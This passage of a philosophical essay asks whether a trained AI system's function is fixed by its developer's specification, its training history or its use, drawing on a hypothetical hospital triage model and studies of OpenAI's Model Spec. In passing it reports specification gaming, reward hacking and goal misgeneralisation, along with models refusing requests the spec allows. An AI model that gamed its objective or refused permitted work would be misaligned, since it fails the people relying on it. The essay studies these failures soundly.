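# What Fixes the Intended Function of a Trained AI System: Specification, Selection History or Use

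## What it is for a trained system to have a function

The function of a thing is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to whatever it happens to do or could be made to do. The function of a heart is to pump blood, and the function of a laptop's fan is to cool the laptop. People also speak this way about trained AI systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from automatic adjustment on large numbers of examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. They say that a spam filter has malfunctioned if it deletes an invitation to a job interview, or that a chatbot that flatters its users has learned the wrong objective. Both complaints rely on a standard for what the system was supposed to do. The source of that standard is less obvious for a trained system than for a hammer, and identifying it changes the diagnosis when something goes wrong.

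A hypothetical hospital buys a model to flag urgent messages among the several thousand its staff send each other every day. The developer trained it on an archive of old messages that nurses had marked as urgent or not. Nearly all the urgent messages in the archive came from intensive care, and nearly everything intensive care sent was urgent, so a model could score very well by flagging whatever came from there, which is what this one does. One night a nurse on a general ward writes that a patient has become confused and that his blood pressure is dropping. The model does not flag the message, and nobody reads it for two hours.

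The same model, message and output can be judged differently depending on what fixes the tool's function. If the contract fixes it, the model malfunctioned, because the developer promised a tool that flags urgent messages. If the function is instead what training strengthened, then on one reading the model worked correctly that night and the fault lies in the archive, because training strengthened the tendency to flag messages from intensive care, which matched the nurses' marks. Or suppose that intensive care has been the tool's only user for two years, that its staff keep renewing the licence because the tool picks their own messages out of the general traffic, and that the ward began to rely on it last week without asking anyone. If use fixes the function, the ward relied on the tool for a job it does not have, and the missed message is a case of misuse.

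Depending on the case, whoever has to act on the incident will repair the model, collect a better archive, or send a notice to the wards. The distinction can also affect who pays for damage. The philosopher Artiga notes in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that many warranties cover damage only if it arose in proper use.

### Function and its neighbours

Behaviour is what a thing does, and anyone can establish it by watching. The hospital's model flags intensive-care messages, but that by itself doesn't establish whether it should. Knowing how often a thing does something is not much help in identifying its function either. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten was actually used to hold papers together, though that is still what paper clips are for. Similarly, her kitchen fire extinguisher is for putting out fires, even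 though it has never put one out.

Capability is broader still. A fork can scrape burnt food off a pan, and in Eaton's view it would still be a fork even if its owner used it for nothing else. The hospital could use its model to count how many messages intensive care sends. A general-purpose language model can write verse, correct a program and draft a fraudulent job application, but these abilities don't show that it is supposed to do all three.

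A goal is something an agent pursues, adapting its behavior as circumstances change. A fire extinguisher has a function but no goals. An AI system might have a goal that is not part of its function, which is one thing people fear when they talk about a wrongly learned objective. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) thought it unclear whether the systems of that time had intent, and knew of no way to formalize the notion mathematically. We can ask what a system is for without settling whether it has intent.

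In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. Every neural network computes one, even a ruined network, so nothing can malfunction in this sense. The "objective function" of machine learning is also a mathematical function, a formula that yields a number.

### Malfunction, misuse and having no such function

An artefact can fail to work without malfunctioning. Nothing is wrong with a car that won't start because its tank is empty, or with a computer that a two-year-old can't operate. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, uses these cases to define malfunction by two conditions. The artefact must fail to perform its intended function, which must be physically possible to perform, and the failure must occur when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function in conditions for which it was designed.

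Baker's definition refers to *intended* function, which already favours one view of where functions come from, but the rest of it works with any function. If the hospital's model has the function of flagging urgent messages from anywhere, the ward's message fell within the conditions of design and the model malfunctioned, but if its function is to sort intensive-care traffic, the message fell outside those conditions. Baker also counts bad design as a source of malfunction, along with poor materials and damage. Her example is the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank exploded on impact. So the model can't be defended on the grounds that it did what its construction made it do, since the Pinto did too.

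When a system is misused, the person using it is at fault. Kenton and colleagues set aside malicious use, and accidental misuse by someone who misunderstands what the output means, to study the faults that designers make. A nurse who took the absence of a flag as proof that a message could wait might be guilty of accidental misuse, but only if the tool was never supposed to support that inference.

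A thing can also fail to do something because it never had that function. The hospital's model does not forecast the weather, but that is not a fault. A spoon with a hole in it, however, is broken, Eaton argues, because there is something it should be able to do and cannot. The philosopher Christopher Boorse has held, against this, that a broken artefact has no function until someone repairs it. Eaton asks what "repair" could then mean, if not restoring the thing's ability to do what it was for all along. That seems right, and it means that a function has to survive the loss of the ability to perform it.

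Hughes (2008), in *An artifact is to use*, offers a rival definition of malfunction as an inability to perform as well as normal items of the same type. This works well for toasters, but copies of a trained model usually have identical parameters, so they all miss ward messages equally. None of them malfunctions if the type is "this model", but all of them may if the type is "tools for flagging urgent messages". Applying the definition therefore requires deciding what type of thing the model is, and for artefacts that question is hard to separate from what the thing is for.

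### What a theory of function has to get right

Artiga collects the demands that philosophers usually make of a theory of artefact function. He grants that none of them has escaped criticism.

First, the theory must separate functions from side effects. A laptop fan hums as reliably as it cools, but only cooling is its function. The hospital's model uses electricity and delays each message by a fraction of a second, and a theory that counted these effects as functions would be useless.

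A function must also set a standard that the thing can fall short of. Eaton, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, counts any measure from which actual things can depart as a standard, so it need not be moral, and a thumbscrew can work well in this sense. Things may also rarely meet the standard. Most shotgun pellets, for example, hit nothing. Theories that equate a thing's function with what it actually contributes to some larger system have trouble accounting for failure, because they imply that an item that stops contributing no longer has a function to fail at.

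A thing's function should also help to explain why it exists and why it has the structure it has. Cooling explains both why the laptop has a fan and why the fan has blades. In the hospital, the model's existence and its structure have different explanations. The need to catch urgent messages explains why anybody paid for a model, while the overlap between intensive care and the nurses' marks explains the model's internal structure. Much of the difficulty with trained systems starts from this split.

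A theory of function has to account for two features of artefacts that biological organs lack. First, the earliest example of a new kind of artefact can have a function. Gideon Sundback's first zipper was for joining two edges of cloth, although there was no earlier zipper to copy. Second, an artefact can have a function that nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform, which philosophers call a phantom function. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for protection against the evil eye. Artiga gives the example of a homeopathic remedy made from duck liver and heart, diluted until nothing of the duck is left. Scientists who object that it cures nobody assume that it is supposed to cure people. An AI counterpart would be a model sold to predict which staff will fall ill next year from the wording of their messages, if that wording carries no information about future illness.

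Philosophers disagree about phantom functions. Baker accepts that the amulet has its function but does not call its failure a malfunction, since no amulet could succeed. Artiga thinks this goes too far, because one can still judge the amulet against what it is supposed to do. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, rejects a proposal by the philosopher Beth Preston on which phantom functions can be proper functions, the kind that set a standard for judging performance. Baker and Artiga would both allow a hospital that had bought the illness predictor to complain, but they disagree about whether to call the predictor's failure a malfunction.

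Eaton adds that a theory should allow functions to change, which matters for software. For example, the cigarette-lighter socket in a car now serves mainly as a power outlet. Artiga would also like a single sense of "function" to cover every artefact, but he ranks this below the other demands.

### How training works

A model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights or parameters. The weights determine which output the model gives for which input. They start out more or less random, and so does the output. The developer then chooses an objective function, often called the loss, which, as Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, returns a large number when the model performs badly and a small one when it performs well. A training program runs the model on some examples, computes the loss, works out for each weight which direction of change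 would lower it, and moves the weight a little that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

This is gradient descent. The program repeats it a very large number of times.

Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in huge collections of text, much of it from the web. Kenton and colleagues explain that all the words of a sentence but the last serve as the input and the last word is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning continues training the same weights on a smaller collection suited to a particular job, such as the hospital's marked archive. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. When nobody can write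 a good scoring rule, a program can learn one from people's judgements. Rudner and Toner report an experiment in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of these judgements, the robot could do a backflip.

Loss and reward are the training signal. The developer has the sentence "flag urgent messages" in mind, and the contract contains it, but nobody writes it into the weights. The training program uses only the messages, the marks and the loss. A developer can add a written instruction to each message, but the model's response to it still depends on its weights.

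### Ideal, design and revealed specification

The terms for describing the gap between what a designer wants and what a trained system does go back to a 2018 overview of AI safety by Ortega and Maini, which Kenton and colleagues credit with some of them. Rudner and Toner illustrate three levels of specification with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a full description of what the designer wants, which is for the mug to be in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in operation.

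Their real example is a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates. It trained the tool on résumés of people it had hired before, which amounted to the design specification "rate highly those who resemble past hires". The tool then gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward, this is commonly called reward hacking. In one racing game, a boat earned the most points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire and never finishing the race. A system can also go wrong when its specification is correct, by competently pursuing an objective that matched the intended one only during training. Google's AI laboratory,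 DeepMind (2022), calls this goal misgeneralisation.

How to classify the hospital's model depends on what "specification" includes. Kenton and colleagues include the data and what the designer failed to foresee about new situations, so in their usage the lopsided archive is a misspecification. Someone who looks only at the nurses' marks, all of which are accurate, could call the specification correct and the learned objective wrong. The revealed specification does not decide between these two classifications, because it is a record of behaviour, and until the ward's message arrived, "flag what is urgent" and "flag intensive care" would have produced almost the same behaviour.

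The word "ideal" also makes the designer's wishes the standard, without any argument that they should be. Rudner and Toner themselves warn that a designer may be malicious or indifferent to harm. Kenton and colleagues leave open whose wants a system should serve (one person's, a company's or everyone's) and whether to infer those wants from instructions or from choices.

### Three candidate answers

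The first answer is that a trained system is supposed to do what its developer intends, as expressed in documents, instructions, training signals and tests. The second, based on selection history, is that the system is supposed to do whatever led the training process to keep or strengthen its current behaviour. The third, based on endorsement, is that the system is supposed to do what the people who use, buy or keep it accept it for, as shown in their choices or considered judgement.

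Theories of ordinary artefacts address many of the same questions. The survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy arranges them by the weight they give to human intentions. At one end are theories on which a designer's or user's purpose immediately confers a function, at the other are theories that rely on a history of copying, and several theories in between combine the two. In writing about AI, ordinary usage supports the view that the developer's intention fixes the function. Kenton and colleagues, for example, describe a misaligned system as one that "does not do what we intended it to do".

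## The developer's specification as the source of function

According to intentionalism, an artefact's function is what its designer, maker or user intends it to do. Someone who complains that a chatbot isn't doing what its makers wanted is applying this theory. Eaton, who rejects it, calls it the dominant view among philosophers who write about artefact function. The theory is appealing because it fits how people make things. A person wants something done, thinks of an object that would do it, and makes it. Anyone who later wonders what the object is for can ask her. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle, whom Eaton quotes, thinks we can find out what a microwave oven is for just by talking to the engineers.

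Intentionalists disagree about what a maker must do to give an object its function. John Searle holds that objects have functions only relative to people who assign them, so no study of the steel would reveal that a screwdriver is for driving screws. Amie Thomasson holds that to make a thing of a certain kind, a maker must also have a largely correct idea of that kind and largely succeed in carrying it out. Baker is more lenient, since she lets the amulet keep its function. The hospital's developer arguably meets even Thomasson's condition, since the tool did flag most of the urgent messages.

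Applied to trained systems, the argument has three premises:

1. An artefact's function is what its maker intends it to do.
2. A trained AI system is an artefact.
3. The maker of a trained AI system is its developer.

It follows that the function of a trained AI system is what its developer intends it to do. The argument needs its premise about the developer because general intentionalism also counts users' intentions. Intensive care staff intended to use the hospital's tool for their own messages, and without that premise an intentionalist has no reason to favor the contract over the staff's intentions.

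The conclusion would be very useful if true. Eaton grants that a maker's idea of an artefact's purpose provides a standard for its performance, so people can tell breakage and misuse from normal working. Intentionalism can also assign a function to Sundback's first zipper, and to a predictor of staff illness that could never work, because somebody had a purpose in mind for each.

### From intentions to specifications

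Nobody can inspect a developer's intentions directly, so developers write them down in a specification. Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, treats a specification as the standard by which people judge a program correct. Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. If the routine turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2, the routine is wrong and the programmer changes the code. But the same statement could also serve as a description. Someone who found the routine on an old disk might label it "puts numbers in ascending order" and, on seeing 1, 3, 2, would cross out the label. A text is a specification if people who find a mismatch correct the program rather than the text.

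A trained system's specification also includes training signals and tests, and these can conflict with the documents, as the hospital's archive did with its contract. An intentionalist can still rank the evidence. The developer chose the archive as a means to the task in the contract, so where the two differ, the contract is the better guide to what the developer intended.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) take a system's design function to be, roughly, what its designers intend it to do. They apply this idea to AI assistants, such as systems that book restaurants or send emails for people. They define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations.

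Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by its function rather than by what it can do. Suppose a system sends an email in a way that its user did not expect. On the functional definition, it is an assistant that has malfunctioned. If an assistant were whatever acts in line with its user's expectations, the system would not be an assistant, and there would be no malfunction to complain about. Gabriel and colleagues draw a comparison with human jobs, where someone is a sales assistant because her contract requires her to recommend products, whether or not she is good at it.

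The definition also separates two faults. A system malfunctions if it fails to realise its intended function, and it functions improperly if it achieves that function through an unintended mechanism. For the two years before the ward joined, the hospital's tool functioned improperly because it picked out urgent messages by their sender. It malfunctioned on the night of the missed message. The distinction is useful because it gives the hospital grounds for complaint before any patient has waited two hours.

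This account requires the developer to have had some intention about the mechanism. If a developer wanted the right messages flagged and didn't care how, no mechanism that flags them would be unintended. Developers of neural networks often have few views about what should happen inside the networks, but most would reject a mechanism that stops working as soon as another ward joins. Perhaps that minimal intention is enough.

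Two features of the definition limit what it can prove. Gabriel and colleagues present it as conceptual engineering. They chose it because it is useful for ethical and political debate, and they do not claim to have discovered what "assistant" or "function" really means. Its success would show that intentionalism is workable for AI but not that it is true. The definition also mentions the user's expectations, so the developer, whose intention settles what the system is for, partly defers to the user.

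### What a current specification contains

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes it and what it is for. One stated purpose is to let people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, which is nearly the question of whether the model has malfunctioned.

The document opens with the company's goals, which are to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to keep OpenAI's licence to operate. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, and it uses the statement of goals to resolve ambiguities in the rest of the text. Intentionalists need to distinguish a maker's goals from an artefact's function anyway, because only some of a maker's intentions can be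 about that function. A toaster company intends its toasters to make money, but a toaster that browns bread is not malfunctioning if it loses the company money.

Most of the remaining text ranks instructions and limits them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the businesses that build products on the model, then those of users. Some rules are fixed, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Others are defaults that people can switch off, so a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get one despite the default against abuse. For grey areas, there are lists of considerations and worked examples. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply provides the plan, and a reply that first demands an ethical justification counts as a violation.

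OpenAI describes its Model Spec as an interface, not an implementation, intended mainly for human readers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its counterpart a constitution. Such texts affect a model's weights through the training signal. In constitution-based training, a language model uses a written principle to criticise or compare answers, and its judgements help determine which answers training makes more likely. In deliberative alignment, developers train a model to reason about the relevant rules before it answers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that language models supply much of the training signal in such methods. The developer's text therefore often affects the weights through another model's interpretation of it.

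OpenAI acknowledges that its models fall short of the text and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a revision, may inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the text, and can never cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations, as the hospital's tool did. Each of these reasons makes sense only if the text sets a standard that the model can fail to meet.

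Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how often OpenAI's models fail to follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the text, each with a note on what compliance would mean in that case. In one, a business has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Only a reply with exactly one haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers took the median of five scores and counted 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

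The exercise shows that a developer can treat its own text as a standard and report that its best models fail to meet it about one time in ten. Guo and Wolfe warn that these percentages do not give the rate of failure in ordinary use. They did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such requests occur, and the requests are simple, with no tricks.

Sometimes only the developer's intention distinguishes a fault from an improvement. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in January 2026 the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at its "Standard" and "Light" settings, because users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally shortened the time at the "Extended" setting, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. From outside, all three settings got faster, but the first two changes were improvements and the third was an error because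 of what OpenAI had intended. This is an easier case than behaviour that comes out of training, because staff choose such settings directly.

### Whether an intention can give an object a function

Eaton doubts that makers' intentions could give even a spoon its function. Shaping materials is a causal process that anybody can watch, and the maker's goal never passes into the object during it. She writes that this would take magic or something like it. A theory of function should be compatible with our best science, and in her view the theory that makers' intentions fix function isn't.

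The intentionalist can answer that nothing has to pass into the object. Function could be like ownership, a relation between a thing and some people, and a house can change owners without any change in its bricks. I think this answers the charge of magic, but a function is meant to help explain a thing's structure, and ownership doesn't explain the shape of a house. The maker's intention does explain the hollow in a hand-made spoon, because it guided her knife. The hospital's model got its structure from the archive, so the developer's intention still supplies a standard for the model but doesn't explain its structure.

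Eaton also points to inventions that came about by accident. Charles Goodyear had been trying to vulcanise rubber and succeeded when he spilled a mixture on a hot stove. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria treatment. Frank Epperson left a fruit drink outside overnight with a stick in it, and it froze into the first popsicle. The usual answer is that the intention came later. Epperson made the first popsicle by accident but intended the next ones. A developer who discovers that a model trained for one task is good at another, and then sells it for that, is in the same position. This answer seems right too, but it means that the decisive intention belongs to whoever notices an effect and decides to keep it. That is hard to distinguish from Eaton's own view that artefacts get their functions from being picked out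 and reproduced for what they do.

Her best example is the phonograph. In 1877 Edison expected people to use his machine for dictation, for talking books for the blind, for preserving the last words of the dying and for clocks that announce the time. Music was almost an afterthought, and he resisted it when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. If the inventor's intention fixed the function, families who played waltzes on the phonograph were misusing it. One can reply that later manufacturers built phonographs for music, and that their intentions fixed the function of their machines. This reply works as long as somebody builds new machines, but it works less well for software, because thousands of companies can adopt the same model, with the same weights, for a purpose its developer never had in mind, without anyone building a new one. Beth Preston has also argued against letting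 makers' intentions fix function in this way.

Eaton would read the hospital's contract as good evidence of the tool's function, because makers usually decide which variants to keep and so usually know what an artefact is for. But she would deny that the contract creates the function. In most cases the two positions imply the same function. They imply different ones when the tool's later history departs from the contract for a long time, as the gramophone's history departed from Edison's plans.

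### Cases the developer never considered

Even if designers' intentions fix a system's function, they may not cover every situation in which someone wants to judge whether the system is working as intended. Carlsmith raises this problem in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that relies heavily on the idea of AI systems behaving as their designers intend. He thinks there may be no answer to whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact, because asteroids lay outside the scope of their intentions.

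A developer's general intention often covers cases the developer did not foresee. The designers of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, did not foresee each of its moves, but they intended it to play well. Similarly, the developer of the hospital's tool never thought about this nurse or this patient, but meant the tool to flag urgent messages, and that intention covers their case. Other cases are harder. Suppose another hospital's software starts sending automatic alerts through the system, all worded as emergencies. The developer was thinking of messages from people, and the intention to flag "urgent messages" does not settle whether the tool is supposed to flag these alerts.

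For such cases, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the behaviour would be unwanted. The intentionalist can reply that the function is what the developer would have intended after thinking about the case. But Carlsmith declines to use "unwanted" everywhere, because people want more from a program than it must do to work properly. He might want a program that plays the game StarCraft to play better, make him money on the stock market or help him find love, but it is not malfunctioning when it fails to. To exclude these wishes, the intentionalist has to count only wishes about what the program is for, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

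The account is not completely circular. Where the developer has stated a task, we can ask how the developer would extend that task to the new case, without considering the stock market. Developers can also prepare for new cases when they write the specification. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs something like case law, and it offers its statement of goals as a guide where the rules are ambiguous. This leaves fewer cases without an answer. Carlsmith also mentions developers who think their system is likely to seek power in ways they don't want, and who deploy it anyway. He counts the resulting behaviour as unintended, though he admits that this choice isn't very principled. It seems the right choice for a theory of function, because catching fire is not part of a toaster's function even if the company that sells it knows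 that some of its toasters will.

### Developers who disagree or change their minds

Many people contribute to a large model's specification, and they need not mean the same thing by it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens of people have contributed text. Treating the adopted text as the company's intention, much as courts treat a statute, only partly solves this problem. OpenAI reports that consensus is often possible once people have to write down the trade-offs precisely, but a text can still contradict itself or leave matters open in ways that no single author intended. Eaton notes that what a speaker means can differ from what her words mean, and this is also true of a committee.

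Zhang and colleagues looked for contradictions and gaps of this kind on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models exhibit in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user who has to address a board of directors in half an hour wants a paragraph saying, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers added variants in which the user already leans towards one of the values. More than 410,000 scenarios remained after they removed refusals and incomplete texts.

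Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each request a language model drew up a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers placed each model's answer on the scale. They then computed

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations (one for each value's scores)

A score of at least 1.5 counted as high because it guarantees that at least two models differ by three or more points. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

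Developers may want different things, so disagreement among models from different companies doesn't show that any specification is flawed. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three language models, each given the full Model Spec, judged the answers by majority vote. An answer failed if the majority judged it non-compliant or ambiguous.

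| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat cases where all five models fail as signs of a defect in the text. If very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. Their example is a request for information that might be dangerous but might also serve legitimate research. A model violates the safety rules if it helps and the principle of assuming the best intentions if it refuses.

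I doubt that outright contradiction is common, even on these figures. The researchers built the scenarios to force conflicts, yet at least one of OpenAI's five models gave an answer that most judges accepted in about 95% of the scenarios where those models disagreed most clearly, so it was possible to comply in those cases. Where all five fail, the fault may lie in the models rather than the specification. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of a tension between factual accuracy and the principle of presenting any point of view. The refusals could equally reflect a fault the models share, since the specification's tobacco example suggests that they should write the essay.

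Disagreement among the judges is a bigger worry for the intentionalist. Any two of them agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers. In the scenarios with the highest disagreement, all five models fail 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection is enough for a failure, compared with 9.7% under majority vote. In one case, a user asked for her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. One judge thought the refusal was what a conscientious employee would do, while another, citing the same document, held that users may have their own material rewritten. The judges are language models, and careful people might do better, but people would also argue over the sentences that divided the judges.

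The specification also left gaps where every model complied with it. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, others only refused, and the judges rated all the responses compliant. Such gaps are partly harmless, because a function need not determine every detail of how it is performed. But training still involves choosing between answers that the specification does not rank. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how language models' stated preferences differ from their revealed ones, notes that where principles conflict or do not cover a case, annotators and training algorithms must decide, with considerable discretion. An annotator's choice might count as a delegated intention of the developer, but it is harder to see how an algorithm's could.

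Developers also revise their specifications. The release notes for the Model Spec record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI clarified how models should handle false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed guidance meant for older models. Revising the text does not change the weights of existing models. In March 2026 Guo and Wolfe tested GPT-4o against a text that was partly newer than the model, and they attribute some of its low score to that. An intentionalist can say either that GPT-4o was malfunctioning or that it was functioning as intended, depending on which version of the text she uses. The model may have met the specification of its own time, but it falls short of the current one. Similarly, a new building code can make an old staircase substandard.

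A worse problem arises if developers revise the text to match the model. OpenAI calls it a serious bug when training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and says that it then adjusts either the behaviour or the text. By Turner's test, a text that developers always revise to match the model is a description rather than a specification. Revising the text can be reasonable, for instance when the model's behaviour turns out to be better than the rule. But the Model Spec remains a standard only if OpenAI sometimes finds a mismatch and changes the model. OpenAI says it usually aims to keep the text zero to three months ahead of current behaviour, which leaves a little room for mismatches.

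### One model with many tasks

The hospital's tool has one job, but a general-purpose language model translates letters, corrects programs and explains tax forms, and its developer did not list these tasks in advance. One could look for a description that covers them all. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) writes the function of an AI system in the form "to predict, recognise or generate X using Y", where the designers' intentions determine X and Y. Such a description can be as specific as one likes, and each refinement picks out a narrower kind of system. No level of detail seems right for a general-purpose model. "To generate text using text" is too broad, because a model that answers every question with a false sentence does that perfectly. "To generate correct tax advice using the user's figures" sets a standard that a model can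 fail, but leaves out nearly everything else the model is for.

The Model Spec suggests a better answer. OpenAI intends the model to follow the instructions of the people entitled to give them, within certain limits. This is a single task in the way that working as a secretary is a single job, and the instructions determine the particular tasks. This explains the haiku case well. The user asked for three haikus, which would normally be the right number, but a business had told the model to write only one, so one is right. The model's weights and OpenAI's intention are the same whether or not the business gives that instruction.

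The lack of a single listed task therefore does not refute intentionalism, but it does mean that the developer now contributes a rule for determining whose wishes count. If a user asks for a translation and gets a summary, the model has failed at its task, and translation was its task on that occasion because the user wanted one. A defender of intentionalism can reply that the user's authority comes entirely from the developer, who could have ranked the instructions differently. That is true, but it will do little to persuade someone who thinks that users fix the function, since the user's wishes still determined the task.

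Another question is whether the function belongs to the model, the whole product or the parts inside the model. OpenAI states that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Ferrario likewise treats a trained model as part of an AI system. A model might behave as the specification requires while the product does not, or the other way round. What holds for the whole model may also not hold for its internal parts, since nobody designed those.

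### Whether developers make what training produces

Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe claim that deep learning models, which are trained neural networks with many layers, do not implement a specification. This calls into question the premises that a trained system is an artefact and that the developer is its maker. In the case of the sorting routine, a programmer reads "in ascending order" and writes a line that compares two numbers and swaps them if the larger comes first. Somebody else can point to that line and say which words of the specification it is meant to satisfy. Nobody can do this for the hospital's model, because nobody set any of its weights to satisfy the word "urgent". If a program can only be correct or incorrect as an implementation of a specification, then it seems that the hospital's model can be neither.

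The intentionalist should accept the observation but resist the conclusion, because whether a text sets the standard for a thing is a separate question from how the thing came about. Someone who commissions a breeder to produce a blue rose has a standard for the result, even though the breeder doesn't assemble the petals. Eaton herself counts living things as artefacts if people have partly shaped them by selective breeding. Similarly, the hospital can hold the model to the contract however the developer produced the model. OpenAI follows this approach in practice. It publishes a text that doesn't address implementation, then tests the outputs.

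A trained model is harder to check against its specification than a conventional program. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine is correct for every possible list by reasoning about its code. Developers test a trained model on a finite number of inputs, and 596 conversations are very few compared with what users will ask. Such tests are also poor at detecting what Gabriel and colleagues call improper functioning. The hospital's tool, for example, would have passed any test made up of messages from intensive care. So the developer's specification may well set the standard for a trained model, but the developer cannot say with confidence whether the model meets it.

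Ferrario's account of retraining raises a different doubt, about who the maker is. Developers retrain models because conditions change, for instance when new treatments appear in a hospital, and Ferrario calls this redesign. Each retraining is then a new act of making with a fresh intention behind it, which seems to help the intentionalist, but it is hard to say that the retrained system is still the same one. On Ferrario's criterion, a system persists only if it keeps its function, its set of commitments (such as "accuracy above 90%") and its level of success in meeting them. In a toy example, the level is 1 for accuracy of at least 90%, 0.5 for between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. A tool that slips from 92% to 85% therefore does not persist, and a numerically different system replaces it.

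That makes it awkward to state the hospital's everyday complaint that *its* tool has got worse, because the complaint requires one tool that was good before and is bad now. Ferrario compares the case to a watch that somebody has taken apart, where the gears on the table are not the watch. But a tool with 85% accuracy looks more like a watch that runs slow, which is still a watch and still supposed to keep time. The intentionalist can allow the complaint by tying the function to what the designers intended and not to how well the tool succeeds. She can then use Ferrario's account of kinds without his account of persistence.

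The doubt about the maker is harder to resolve. In another of Ferrario's examples, a company sells two hospitals copies of a tool that detects small bone fractures in X-ray images. One hospital retrains its copy with carefully chosen and varied images, the other rarely and with poorer data. Ferrario uses the case to argue that the two copies are no longer the same system. If retraining is redesign, both hospitals have also become designers. Suppose the second hospital retrained its copy only on wrists, because its surgeons cared about wrists, and the tool now misses a broken ankle. The company intended the tool to find fractures in any bone, but the hospital that made it what it is today did not. Intentionalism bases function on the maker's intention, and here two makers intended different things.

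## Selection history as the source of function

The selected-effects theory, also called the etiological theory, holds that a thing's function is the effect that led some past process of selection to keep things of its type. In the case of the fracture tool, retraining at the second hospital strengthened whatever helped the tool find wrist fractures. The theory bases function on facts of this kind. The two hospitals could disagree about whose intentions count, but there is a record of what retraining did to each copy.

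Philosophers of biology developed the theory for organs, which have no designer whose intentions could fix their function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thudding sound. Hearts exist today partly because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The sound did not contribute to this, so on this theory the heart's function is to pump blood, not to thud.

### From Wright's formula to Neander's

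In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula with two clauses. The function of X is Z if and only if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Clause (a) excludes lucky accidents. Eaton borrows an example from Wright in which a small nut comes loose in an engine and happens to land where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. The nut is there because it came loose, not because it adjusts the valve, so adjusting the valve is not its function. Clause (b) excludes what a thing does to get where it is. Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to haemoglobin, but the binding is not a result of its being there.

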